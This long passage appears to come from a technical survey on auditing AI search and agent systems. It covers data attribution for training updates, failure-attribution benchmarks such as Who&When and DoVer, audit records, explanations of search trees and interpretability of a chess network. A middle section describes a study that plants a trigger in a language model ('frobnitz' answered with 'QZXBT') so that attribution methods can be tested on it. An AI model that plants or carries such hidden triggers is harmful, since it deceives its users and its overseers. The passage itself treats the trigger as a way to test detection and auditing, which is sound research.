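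For a single TTT-Discover update, an auditor can measure each group's effect directly instead of estimating it. The auditor loads the weights and optimiser state from just before the update, leaves out one of the eight groups of attempts and repeats the update from the stored text. Repeating the update once with all eight groups and once without each group requires no new attempts. A full training step costs about $10 including generation, so the nine repeats should cost less than $90. Removing a whole group is cleaner than removing one attempt, because β and the weights of the other 63 attempts depend on every reward in the group.

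#### Keep the later data or collect it again?

Questions that span more than one update are harder to answer. Suppose an auditor wants to know what would have happened if the model had not learned from one attempt in batch 10. The auditor can keep the recorded attempts from batches 11 to 50 and repeat only the updates, or have the altered model write new attempts from batch 11 onwards, which would cost about $400.

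*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) shows that an experience can look helpful when the later data is held fixed but harmful when the learner collects new data, or the reverse. Rege also proves that, in general, no amount of replaying recorded data can reveal the experience's effect when the learner collects new data. The exception is when the learner affects future data only through its choice of actions, the probabilities of those actions are known, and the recorded run could also have produced whatever the altered learner would do.

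A search system with logged token probabilities and a fixed evaluator comes close to that exception. But the correction would multiply probability ratios over thousands of later attempts, and a few extreme ratios would dominate the result. In practice, the auditor probably has to rerun the system.

### How well the estimates match retraining

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that exact attribution requires retraining. This soon becomes unaffordable, since repeating a TTT-Discover run once for each of its 25,600 attempts would cost about $12.8 million. Researchers therefore test estimates against a sample of retrained models.

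The standard test is the linear datamodeling score, which *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and use the influence estimates to predict how each retrained model will behave. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. For GPT-2, an early language model, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 models, each retrained on half the data. Running TTT-Discover 100 times would cost $50,000.

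*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran this test for PPO on two simulated robots. It estimates how the effect of removing a sample carries through the later updates. A fuller version of the estimator also accounts for the different data the altered model would collect.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, later updates only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
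| RL-IF, later updates and later data | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF beats TracIn, but a correlation of about 0.2 is too weak to support a claim about any individual attempt. Some of the weakness may come from the test, because random variation between retrained models lowers even a good method's score. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* derives corrections for this. When Liu and colleagues kept the later data fixed and removed single samples, their estimates closely followed the true effects for up to five rounds of training, while TracIn's did so for only one.

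Liu and colleagues conclude from the two nearly identical rows that changes in later data add little, but the evidence is thin. The experiment covered only two consecutive rounds, so the altered model had little opportunity to collect different data, whereas a TTT-Discover run has 50 updates. The result also shows only that their approximation of the effect did not improve the predictions. The true effect could still be large, and they accept that it may matter more in other settings.

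Even in small tasks, a sample's measured effect depends on how far ahead one looks. In Lunar Lander, Liu and colleagues found samples that seemed harmful to the next update but helped in the long run, including one that steadied the spacecraft.

The scores work better for choosing training data than for explaining a result, because a filter can use rough scores as long as they are right on average over many samples. Liu and colleagues removed the samples with the most negative scores and retrained on the rest. Across six control tasks, this reduced the data needed to match standard training by an average of 42.8 per cent, but scoring and retraining made each round take 62 to 128 per cent longer. When they trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to write less toxic text, each step took about 50 per cent longer.

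#### A planted behaviour with a known cause

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution methods on a behaviour whose origin was known. Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". After a short supervised warm-up, reinforcement learning gave a bonus to some of the early attempts that contained "QZXBT", and the attribution methods had to identify those attempts.

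Retraining without the rewarded attempts confirmed the cause in an earlier, closely matched setup. The share of test prompts that triggered the behaviour fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other attempts at random had no effect.

The gradient methods found the training steps where the model learned anything at all, but among those steps, none of the methods was clearly better than chance at finding the rewarded attempts. Overall, they made 4.1 to 4.9 times as many correct identifications as chance. Ranking the steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance and matched or beat the best method in two of the three runs.

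Nautiyal traces the problem to the training method, GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their spread. Any group whose rewards vary therefore gets an update of similar size, and the planted bonus made rewards vary. TTT-Discover's β also sets each group's weights at a fixed distance from equal weights, so a similar problem could arise there, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Scoring attempts one by one was also unreliable. Nautiyal measured how often a method ranked an attempt with the behaviour above one without it, after adjusting for fluency, where 0.5 is chance. For one trained model, the result was 0.624 with one set of generated attempts and 0.526 with another, so a single test could have suggested either that the method worked or that it was little better than chance. The gradient of the trigger word pointed in the expected direction in all three runs, so scoring individual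 passages may work better than scoring whole attempts. This single-author study covered one small model and one artificial behaviour, so the size of these effects may not carry over to larger systems.

Two of the difficulties were record-keeping failures. The training logs held hashes rather than text, so Nautiyal had to analyse newly generated attempts instead of the originals. Another training run resumed from an interrupted one and mixed the checkpoints of both. A check on the starting state and the total number of attempts caught this, but a simple check that training had happened did not.

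Auditors should use gradient estimates to shortlist attempts, then retrain without them. A second retraining should leave out the same number of randomly chosen attempts, and a ranking by gradient size should serve as a control. Both retrainings need several seeds, because the strength of Nautiyal's planted behaviour ranged from 40 to 100 per cent between runs with identical settings.

### Weights, instructions and memory

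All of this assumes that learning changes the weights of the model that writes the solutions. It can also change the instructions and tools that the model receives. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *HARNESSTTT*, compared the possibilities. In their system, an executor writes the solutions, and a second model, the harness proposer, writes the executor's prompt, reusable procedures, tools and control settings. (Gupta and colleagues use "harness" more narrowly, for the selection rules.)

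A reward can update the executor's weights, the harness proposer's weights or only the context. The context is the text and tools that frozen models carry from one round to the next. Ma and colleagues tested all three on two mathematical problems, using the same starting model, evaluator and initial harness. The table gives normalised scores after 128 rollouts, where a rollout is one extended attempt by either model.

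| What the reward changes | Erdős problem | Second autocorrelation inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Harness proposer's weights | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Context only | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Executor's weights | below the plotted range | 0.26 |

Training the harness proposer also gave the best final result on both problems, with half as many executor rollouts as the version that trained the executor, because the harness proposer used the other half. But each result comes from a single run, and the executor version was a scaled-down imitation of TTT-Discover, with 320 rollouts instead of the original's 25,600 attempts. The comparison therefore supports training the harness proposer when the number of rollouts is small, but gives little evidence about which method would do better when it is large.

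What an auditor can inspect also depends on which model is trained. If the reward trains the executor, which writes the code, a good idea with a bug in its code earns a low score, and the update makes both the idea and the bug less likely. *Evolving in Thought Space* therefore argues for training only a small model that writes guidance for a frozen executor. Because the guidance is ordinary text, an auditor can give it to the executor several times and see whether the guidance or its execution failed. On a shape-packing task, this design scored 83.19, against 83.72 for training the 120-billion-parameter executor directly, and adapting the small model cost about 58 per cent less.

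A harness can be tested in a similar way. Ma and colleagues developed a harness with a 9-billion-parameter model and then ran five other executors with it. The executors' average scores were 1.2 to 13.4 points higher than with the initial harness. Each executor had only one search seed, so the individual gains are rough estimates.

#### Learning without changing any weights

On 13 tasks, Ma and colleagues also compared the initial harness with one revised by a frozen model and one from a trained model. The frozen model's revisions improved the result on 12 of the 13 tasks.

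| Task | Initial harness | Revised by frozen model | From trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem (lower is better) | 0.4566 | 0.3958 | 0.3809 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 1.478 | 2.370 | 2.636 |
| Hadamard problem (higher is better) | 0.361 | 0.517 | 0.921 |

Revision without training achieved 80 per cent of the total improvement on the Erdős problem, 77 per cent on circle packing and 28 per cent on the Hadamard problem. The weights did not change during those runs, so an audit trail that recorded only checkpoints would contain no explanation for the gains.

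The effects of weights and context can also depend on each other. In the made-up radix-sort case, suppose the prompt included a summary of an earlier, unfinished radix sort. With the summary, the new weights had a 92 per cent chance of producing a correct version in 512 attempts. If removing it cuts their chance per attempt from 0.005 to 0.0002, their chance over the batch falls to 10 per cent. By the same calculation that gave 95 per cent for the update, 89 per cent of the successes are in excess of what the model would have produced without the summary. The two figures overlap, as leave-one-out scores do, so neither is a share of the credit.

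To run such a test, an auditor needs the exact context of each call as well as the checkpoint. Besides the prompt, sampling settings and limits, the audit trail should include:

- the version of every summary, retrieved memory and instruction in the prompt
- the code of each tool and of any program that runs between the model's steps
- the model or person behind each change, and the results they had seen when making it
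- changes that the system rejected or repaired

HarnessTTT rebuilds its digest of past experience every round from the current best program, the current harness and a few scores, and shortens the program and harness to fit. Unless the operator saves each digest, nobody can reconstruct exactly what the harness proposer read in an earlier round. HarnessTTT also drops a faulty tool after two failed repair attempts, so the final harness contains no trace of it.

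These records also matter for repairs. For example, a faulty evaluator may have rewarded a broken sorting routine. Even after engineers clean the archive and restore an earlier checkpoint, the model may write the same routine again if its prompt still contains a summary that describes the routine as a success.

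## Finding the step at which a run went wrong

A search can lose a good solution at several points, and each loss shows up in a different record. The checks below follow a candidate solution from the model's output to the final choice. This order is a suggestion, not an established procedure.

| Fault | Record to check | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer never wrote a good candidate | Full output of every model call, including rejected and cut-off ones | No output contains a better solution |
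| The search never expanded it | Q, P, n and exclusions at each search step | A good candidate has a visit count of 0 |
| The search expanded it but misjudged it | The candidate exactly as scored, with the evaluator's raw output | A fresh evaluation gives a much higher score |
| The system judged it correctly but did not select it | Final selection rule, pool and measurements | A better candidate than the output was available |
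| The evaluator rewarded the wrong thing | The winner, the evaluator version and its test inputs | The winner does badly on independent tests |

If the run ended with a low score, the auditor can start with the first row. If it ended with a high score but a disappointing result, the auditor should check the last row first, because every score in the log is suspect. This happened on the task where Oved and colleagues' evaluator accepted a program that scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions.

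The first fault is hard to establish in a large run. Even if an auditor finds no good candidate among 299 randomly chosen attempts, 1 per cent of all attempts could still be good, which would be 256 attempts in a TTT-Discover run. The second and third faults can look alike. TTT-Discover scores each program before deciding whether to expand it, so a wrong score can keep a good program from ever being expanded. The auditor should therefore rescore a neglected candidate before blaming the search rule.

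A run can have several faults, so it helps to check for every fault on the list. In the made-up choice between actions A, B and C, the program played A after 20 simulations. This run had the second fault, because the program had never tried C, the best of the three. It also had the fourth, because the program had correctly measured B as better than A but did not select it.

The list shows where a loss occurred, but not why. The proposer may have missed a good solution because it was a weak model, or because the search rule kept giving it poor programs to build on. To tell which, the auditor can give the same checkpoint a better starting program and draw new samples.

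### Failure attribution and the Who&When benchmark

Most research on this kind of diagnosis, called failure attribution, concerns AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out a task step by step, often with tools such as a web browser. The aim is to identify the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step, where that agent made the critical mistake.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that later studies have largely adopted. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ with a mistake by agent i at step t, and let τ′ be the run with a correct action in its place. The mistake is decisive if

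Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. This is the but-for test applied to a single step.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failure logs from 127 systems in which agents with different roles work together on questions that require web research. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log, which took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log.

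Zhang and colleagues then asked the language model GPT-4o to find the labelled agent and step. Reading the whole log at once worked best for agents, with an average accuracy of 53.5 per cent. Reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake worked best for steps, but reached only 14.2 per cent. Both figures appear in the abstract as results of "the best method", although they come from two different methods. Random guessing would average about 21 per cent for agents and 12 per cent for steps, so the step result was barely better than chance. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero.

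Even when the methods are unreliable on any single run, an operator could use them to find a weak component across many runs. On the logs of one hand-built system, all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures.

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several with simple prompts in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. GPT-5.6 Terra found the labelled step in 52 per cent of the shorter logs, and Opus 4.8 found it in 39 per cent of the longer ones (11 of 28). With so few longer logs, its true rate on these could be anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent.

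### Complete inputs and dependency graphs

Some of the difficulty comes from incomplete logs. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the full prompt it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of the failures in Who&When from such logs. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, records every prompt, response and tool call in 220 failed runs from three systems, along with each system's settings and code. They gave a GPT-4o agent different parts of this record and measured how often it found the agent and step labelled as responsible for the failure.

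| Record available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No settings or system description | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports a 76 per cent relative improvement in step accuracy, from 17 to 30 per cent, which is a gain of 13 percentage points. Missing inputs did more damage than missing settings, which supports storing the exact prompt of every call in a search system too. If the proposer writes a sorting routine that fails on negative numbers, an auditor needs the prompt to tell whether the proposer was weak or the task description left out negative numbers.

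Chen and colleagues instead define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later component is meant to catch a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that component misses it. In the sorting example, the proposer writes the faulty routine at step 3 and the test suite passes it at step 5. Zhang and colleagues' rule would normally select step 3, while Chen and colleagues' rule selects step 5. The second rule suits search systems better, because in these systems the proposer is expected to write many bad programs and the evaluator is meant to reject them. A report should state which rule it follows, since the two can assign the same failure to different components.

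#### DeFA

An error and its visible effects may be many steps apart. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents DeFA, a method that uses a language model to reconstruct the links between them. DeFA first builds an event dependency graph, which connects each step to the earlier steps whose information it used. It then lists steps that may have broken the task's requirements and builds a failure propagation graph by tracing where each listed step's information came from and which later steps relied on that step. In a final call, the model compares the steps in this second graph and picks the decisive one.

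In one Who&When log, the task was to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, a web agent retrieved a table that correctly placed *Demon Slayer* tenth in one list. At step 16, another agent overlooked that entry and used the film below it instead. The answer at step 19 was five, but the correct count was six. The graph connects steps 12, 16 and 19, and comparing the table with its later use shows that the mistake occurred at step 16.

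With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA found the labelled step in 52.7 per cent of Who&When logs, against 43.5 per cent for the best of seven other methods. The links seem to account for much of the gain. Accuracy fell to 40.2 per cent when Deng and colleagues hid the links from the final call but kept the same candidate steps. DeFA's accuracy was only 17.2 per cent on long logs, those with 33 to 130 steps.

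A search system can record many of these links instead of having a model infer them, because its own software inserts the earlier attempts into each prompt. But the record would not show which of those attempts influenced the output.

The links between steps matter because the step that looks most suspicious is often a consequence of the original error. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. In one of their examples, a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page, and the failed attempts to recover look more suspicious than the click. Their method passes part of each step's suspicion score back to the earlier steps it depended on. Similarly, if forty descendants of one sorting routine all crash on empty lists, the auditor should look for the first ancestor with that bug before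 examining the forty separately.

### What happens inside the model that reads the log

Zheng and colleagues investigated why small models do so badly at this task. They ran seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on Who&When logs and recorded the models' activations at the end of each step. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of those activations, to identify the failing step.

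They also tried to improve the models' own answers with a method they call grafting. Some attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier text it draws on, tended to focus on the failing step. Others strongly affected which step number the model gave. Grafting takes a vote among up to five heads of the first kind and adds the winning step to the signal from the second kind. The table shows step accuracy on the shorter logs for four of the models.

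| Model | Best prompting method | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 23.8% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 14.3% | 47.6% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3B | 22.2% | 46.0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 4B | 11.1% | 44.4% | 22.2% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the failing step that doesn't appear in their answers. The probe results alone are weak evidence for this, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the prompted models did not. A probe can also learn where errors usually occur. Chen and colleagues found that failures in two of their three systems clustered in the early steps, so a classifier given only a step's position might do fairly well, but the comparison doesn't include one.

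Grafting provides better evidence because it changes the model's own answer and raised step accuracy above the best prompting method in all 14 combinations of model and log type. However, it also needs labelled examples to choose the heads, and the best prompting method identified the agent more accurately in three of the 14 combinations.

Probing and grafting are of limited practical use to an auditor because they require access to the weights, and because the best commercial models scored higher with a simple prompt than any of the small models did with either method. The study does give a reason for caution when a model reports no fault, since the log may still contain signs of a fault that the model's answer omits.

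### Testing a suspected step

A judgement from a log about which step went wrong is only a hypothesis, because the log does not show what would have happened if the agent had acted correctly. DeFA uses a language model to predict this, but does not run the alternative.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) found that such judgements can differ greatly from measured results. The study tracked an agent's probability of success through its failed runs and identified the interval in which each run was decided. A human annotator with a software background named a mistake in 23 of 30 failed runs. Only 2 of those labels fell inside the decisive interval, and 10 came after the point of no return. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 19 of the runs and placed one label inside the interval. The exact rates are uncertain because there was only one human annotator, but both the annotator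 and the model mostly chose steps where the chance of success had already dropped or did not change.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for "do-then-verify", tests a hypothesis about where a run went wrong by changing the suspected step. It first splits the log into trials, each of which begins when the system makes a new plan. For each trial, a language model names a suspected step and writes a correction, either to the plan or to an instruction from the coordinating agent to another agent. DoVer then restores the state just before that step, applies the correction and continues the run from there. It repeats this three times because the agents' behaviour varies between runs.

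A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if fewer than two succeed and at least two follow the correction without making much progress. It counts as partly validated if the reruns follow the correction and make clear progress without succeeding. Any other result is inconclusive.

| Tasks | Trials tested | Reruns that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
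|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA questions in Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| Other GAIA questions, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| GSMPlus mathematics problems | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

In one refuted case, the hypothesis was that a web agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to do so again did not help. In an inconclusive case, the correction told the agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen instead. After the researchers added the missing tool and fixed the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

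In the first three rows, DoVer validated or refuted 95 of 234 hypotheses (41 per cent), and 53 per cent were inconclusive. The paper's conclusion that DoVer verifies or falsifies "most hypotheses" therefore holds only for the easiest GAIA questions.

Even a validated hypothesis needs a control, because some failed runs would succeed on a second attempt without any correction. Suppose an unchanged rerun succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The chance that at least two of three succeed is

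3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%,

so about one useless correction in ten would pass the test. An auditor should run the same number of continuations from the same point with no edit and compare the two success rates. The content of the correction matters as well. If it includes a helpful hint, it may rescue a run in which the original step was perfectly reasonable.

Chen and colleagues use a shorter test on TraceElephant. They correct a suspected step, continue for three steps and check whether the expected improvement appears. This raised step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. Stopping early reduces the influence of later random events, but an improvement over three steps doesn't show that the whole run would have succeeded.

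### When there is no single correct answer

#### Disputed labels

All the accuracy figures depend on the benchmark's labels, which experts often disagree about. The three Who&When annotators were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. When Ma, Zhang and colleagues reviewed the 29 GAIA cases in the hand-built part of the benchmark, they judged 14 of the labels uncertain. Nine of those logs contained several trials with separate mistakes, five involved a misunderstanding between agents, and in seven the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. Some logs had more than one of these problems. GPT-5 matched the label in 53 per cent of the clear cases and 7 per cent of the uncertain ones.

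Annotators still disagree about which step went wrong when they have better records. TraceElephant's annotators had complete traces, but the agreement between their independent step labels was 0.64 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) used a majority vote among three annotators, but in some software-engineering runs no two of them chose the same step.

When reviewers disagree about the step at which a run went wrong, benchmark creators usually settle the matter by discussion or a vote. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead treats the disagreement as information about the failure. This approach is better for an audit report because a reader learns more from "two reviewers chose step 12 and one chose step 16" than from a single agreed number. Investigators can also test each step the reviewers chose as a possible cause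 of the failure.

#### Errors that are jointly responsible

Suppose the proposer writes a radix sort that mishandles negative numbers, and the test machine lacks a library that the sort needs. The score stays at 0 if only the sort is fixed, because the program still crashes, and if only the library is installed, because the program gives wrong answers. A DoVer-style test would probably reject each hypothesis, although both faults are real.

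In Zhang and colleagues' original definition, later actions in the alternative run are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", so correcting the first fault would also correct the second, and the first would count as decisive. Taken literally, the definition could even count a harmless early slip as decisive, because correcting everything after it would lead to success anyway. DoVer leaves the later steps to the system, which is a stricter test and closer to what an engineer can repair.

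When no single correction works, the auditor should try correcting two faults at a time. Five suspected faults make ten pairs, and testing each pair three times takes 30 reruns. A graph of how the errors depend on one another can reduce that number. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) build such a graph in *EDGE* and use reruns to check some of its links.

#### Errors that the system later repaired

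An error that a later step fully corrected is not decisive, even if it is the most obvious mistake in the log. This is one reason DeFA gives the model summaries of later segments, which can show whether the run used, corrected or abandoned a piece of information.

An error can waste part of a run's budget even if it is later repaired. Suppose the evaluator crashed on every program in the first 20 of 50 batches, an engineer then fixed it, and the run ended just short of its target. The later batches contain no trace of the fault, but the run lost 40 per cent of its attempts to it. The auditor can test the effect of that loss by continuing the run for another 20 batches, which would cost about $200 at TTT-Discover's rate of about $10 per batch.

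### From transcripts to search trees

These results come from transcripts in which a few agents work towards one answer, but a search over programs is structured differently. In normal operation, TTT-Discover leaves about 97 per cent of its attempts out of its archive. A method that looks for mistakes would flag thousands of these attempts, most of them unrelated to the failure.

Some agent traces also form trees. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a tree in which each branch is a subtask or tool call. The final answer may need every branch, so a single failure can ruin it, whereas the branches of a search tree are alternatives and only one has to succeed. The paper also uses a model of normal behaviour to score steps and select the most unusual 20 per cent for closer inspection. It presents the scores only as a way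 to choose candidates, not as evidence of responsibility. On a search tree, this filter might select rare original ideas along with the errors.

Labelling rules for exploratory steps are a better model. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) treats an agent that tries several different search terms as a special case. If the agent repeats an equivalent query after getting the same useless result, every repetition counts as contributing to the failure. By analogy, one failed radix sort is ordinary exploration, but thirty nearly identical ones with the same bug suggest a problem with the search rule or the prompt.

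The decisive-step definition also works poorly for individual attempts. In TTT-Discover, 64 attempts share each starting solution, so correcting one may change nothing if another was just as good. It makes more sense to test decisions that affect many attempts, such as which program to expand, what to include in the prompt, how to score a result and when to stop. These decisions are easier to examine than an agent's conversation because the log contains the numbers behind them. An auditor can query the log for every well-scored program with a visit count of 0, without having a language model read millions of tokens.

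DoVer's approach carries over best. Suppose the auditor suspects that the sorting run failed because it never expanded a promising radix sort in batch 40 of 50. The auditor restores the archive and weights from just before that batch, forces the search to expand the radix sort, and lets the run continue. Running three continuations with the change and three without would cost roughly $660, since each covers the last 11 batches at about $10 per batch. With so few runs, only a large difference would be convincing. The auditor can first try a cheaper test, using the batch-40 weights to generate a few hundred attempts at improving the radix sort, at about 2 cents each. If none improves on it, expanding it would probably not have saved the run.

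The agent benchmarks also assume that success was possible, since each task has a known answer or a set of tests. But a search for a better mathematical bound may fail because no better bound exists. No step was decisive in that case, so a method that always selects one will select a step that did no harm.

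## What a complete record does not explain

Even when every field has been recorded and every suspected step tested, few people can tell from a search tree with thousands of nodes why the system did what it did. Several research groups have therefore built programs that describe the tree in sentences. These descriptions can be wrong about the tree. They also can't explain the numbers that a neural network supplied to it, because the tree doesn't contain the computation that produced them.

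### Explanations written from the search tree

The simplest method fills gaps in fixed sentences, as the game-playing program of Kowalski and colleagues does. Such a program should not miscopy a number, but its wording can still mislead. In the Gomoku position where the search passed over 95 moves with higher estimates, the program labels 89 of the 221 available moves "highly likely win" and calls the position balanced. The best-rated alternative had an estimated winning chance of 100 per cent. The chosen move had 1,111 visits, while one alternative had only 5, so many of those "likely wins" probably rest on a few simulated games. Printing the visit count beside each estimate would have shown this.

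*Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes LogiEx, a system that explains the decisions of a planner that assigns vehicles to passengers who have booked rides. People ask about a decision in their own words, and a language model sorts each question into one of 26 types. It then translates the question into variables and a logical statement, guided by examples for that type. Ordinary code evaluates the statement on the search tree, and a language model writes up the result.

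Some questions need a number from a single node, and others need an average over many nodes. The hardest questions compare two branches. For these, LogiEx uses computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about branching futures, such as "on every path from here, the vehicle stays within its capacity". For general questions about how the search works, LogiEx retrieves passages from a 3,000-word knowledge base.

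An and colleagues tested LogiEx on 620 questions. With a GPT-4 model, its first answers scored 72.1 per cent for factual consistency, against 42.3 per cent for GPT-4o alone. With Llama 3.1, the score rose from 25.8 to 67.9 per cent. Even with the logic, more than a quarter of first answers fell short on factual consistency. The scores come from an automatic text checker, and the three-page paper doesn't specify how much of the tree the plain models received, so part of the gap may be due to missing data.

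The logic also has to be rebuilt for each new problem. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, therefore let a language model read the tree directly. The model identifies which state, action or path a question concerns. A rule-based check with a person in the loop then determines whether the tree has enough evidence to answer it. If it doesn't, the planner runs more simulations from the relevant node before the model writes its answer.

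| | LogiEx | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What interprets the tree | Code written for each kind of evidence | A language model |
| When evidence is missing | No extra search described | More simulations from the relevant node |
| Moving to a new problem | Experts write new variables, logic and scoring code | Intended to need no new logic |
| Test | 620 questions about vehicle assignment | 21 questions about a small grid game |

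In the made-up choice between actions A, B and C, the extra simulations would reveal C's value of 0.80, although the original search never visited C. That value helps answer whether C would have been better, but it can't be part of the reason the program played A. The log should therefore mark every node added after the decision, and the explanation should separate evidence from the original search from evidence added later.

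#### A sample answer that contradicts itself

The grid game is FrozenLake, in which an agent tries to cross slippery ice without falling into holes. Lu and colleagues' system correctly identified the type of question in 18 of 21 cases and the action the question was about in 15. The check for missing evidence was right every time, but that is little evidence about the language model, which did not perform the check.

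Lu and colleagues checked whether each final answer mentioned the agent's choice, the risks and the action in the question. Fifteen of the 21 answers passed every check. The true rate could be from about 48 to 89 per cent, and two of the component counts differ between the paper's text and table. More importantly, a keyword check tests only whether an answer mentions the risk, so an answer with the wrong figure would also pass.

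The paper's own sample answer shows the problem. Asked why the agent went left, the system answered that Left had the highest average value and that it had rejected Down and Right because of their high risk. It gave these figures:

| Action | Average value | Risk in the argument | Risk in the data section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (chosen) | −0.733 | – | 58.4% |
| Down | −0.789 | 34.1% | 78.4% |
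| Right | −0.761 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The answer gives two different risk rates for Down, 78.4 per cent and 34.1 per cent. If the higher rate is right, Left was the safest of the three actions, but if the lower rate is right, Down was much safer than Left and the argument about risk fails. Lu and colleagues criticise the answer for its length and for leaving out the fourth action, Up, but do not mention the contradiction. Without a figure for Up, a reader also can't confirm that Left had the highest value.

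An operator can prevent this kind of error by having a program copy the numbers from the log and letting the language model write only the words around them. Otherwise, a program should compare every figure in the text with the log before anyone reads it. The word "because" needs a different check. If the planner chose by average value alone, the risk rates describe the actions accurately but played no separate part in the choice. An auditor can test this by changing the value or the risk rate and rerunning the choice.

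### Right moves that a chess network drops

Even an accurate explanation goes no further back than the network's outputs. It can show that the search neglected a move because the network gave the move a prior of 0.05, but not why the network produced that value. To study that, researchers have to examine the activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program trained in the same way as AlphaZero. The paper identifies 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", positions in which the network's intermediate layers put the right move first but its final output did not. The same filters yielded 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, so forgotten puzzles were not rare in this sample. They are less common in a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where the reported results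 imply about 450.

#### The logit lens

The Leela network has 15 layers. Each layer adds to a running description of the position, and an output stage called the policy head turns the final description into a probability for each move. The logit lens applies the policy head to the description from an earlier layer, which shows what the network would output if the later layers added nothing.

The lens needs one adjustment for Leela, because the network rescales the description after each layer's contribution. Sandmann and colleagues set the later layers' contributions to zero but kept the rescaling. Other versions of the lens train a separate decoder to read the earlier layers, but theirs does not. Because that decoder is trained to match the final output, it would tend to hide the disagreements this study examines.

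The policies read from different layers played chess against one another as a check that the readings made sense. The policy read from the input alone had an Elo rating of 351. The rating rose to 1,082 after the eleventh layer, 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 for the full network. The intermediate readings are therefore weak but meaningful chess policies.

The lens shows what a shortened network would do, but no one uses that network in a real game. A middle layer can also rank a move first for a poor reason. In one puzzle that the network solves, a losing queen check leads after the tenth layer with 49 per cent, and a rook move leads after the thirteenth with 52 per cent. The full network gives the correct knight sacrifice 88 per cent. Even when a middle layer ranks the right move first, it might be applying a crude rule, such as favouring checks, that happens to fit the position.

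#### Evidence that the network had looked ahead

Sandmann and colleagues therefore tested whether the network had computed the moves that follow. Earlier research had found that Leela's network represents future moves internally, even without a search. They repeated three of its tests on the forgotten puzzles.

In the first test, activation patching, they replaced the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered board and measured the effect on the probability of the right move. Patching the destination square of the player's next move had an unusually large effect. By their criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 puzzles they could test this way.

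The second test cut one connection that carries information about that later move back to the first move. In 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move ranked first after the fourteenth layer, this cut displaced the right move from first place 29.9 per cent of the time. Cutting all 4,095 other connections in the same part of the network displaced it 9.8 per cent of the time. In the third test, a small classifier trained on the activations predicted the later move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles.

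The results are good evidence that the look-ahead mechanism was working in most of these positions, but they don't show that every dropped move came from it. Cutting the connection left the right move in first place in about 70 per cent of the cases. The remaining 29.9 per cent is a minimum for the share that depended on the information it carries, because that information can also travel by other routes. The abstract claims to have ruled out a failure of look-ahead, which is more than the evidence supports for any individual puzzle.

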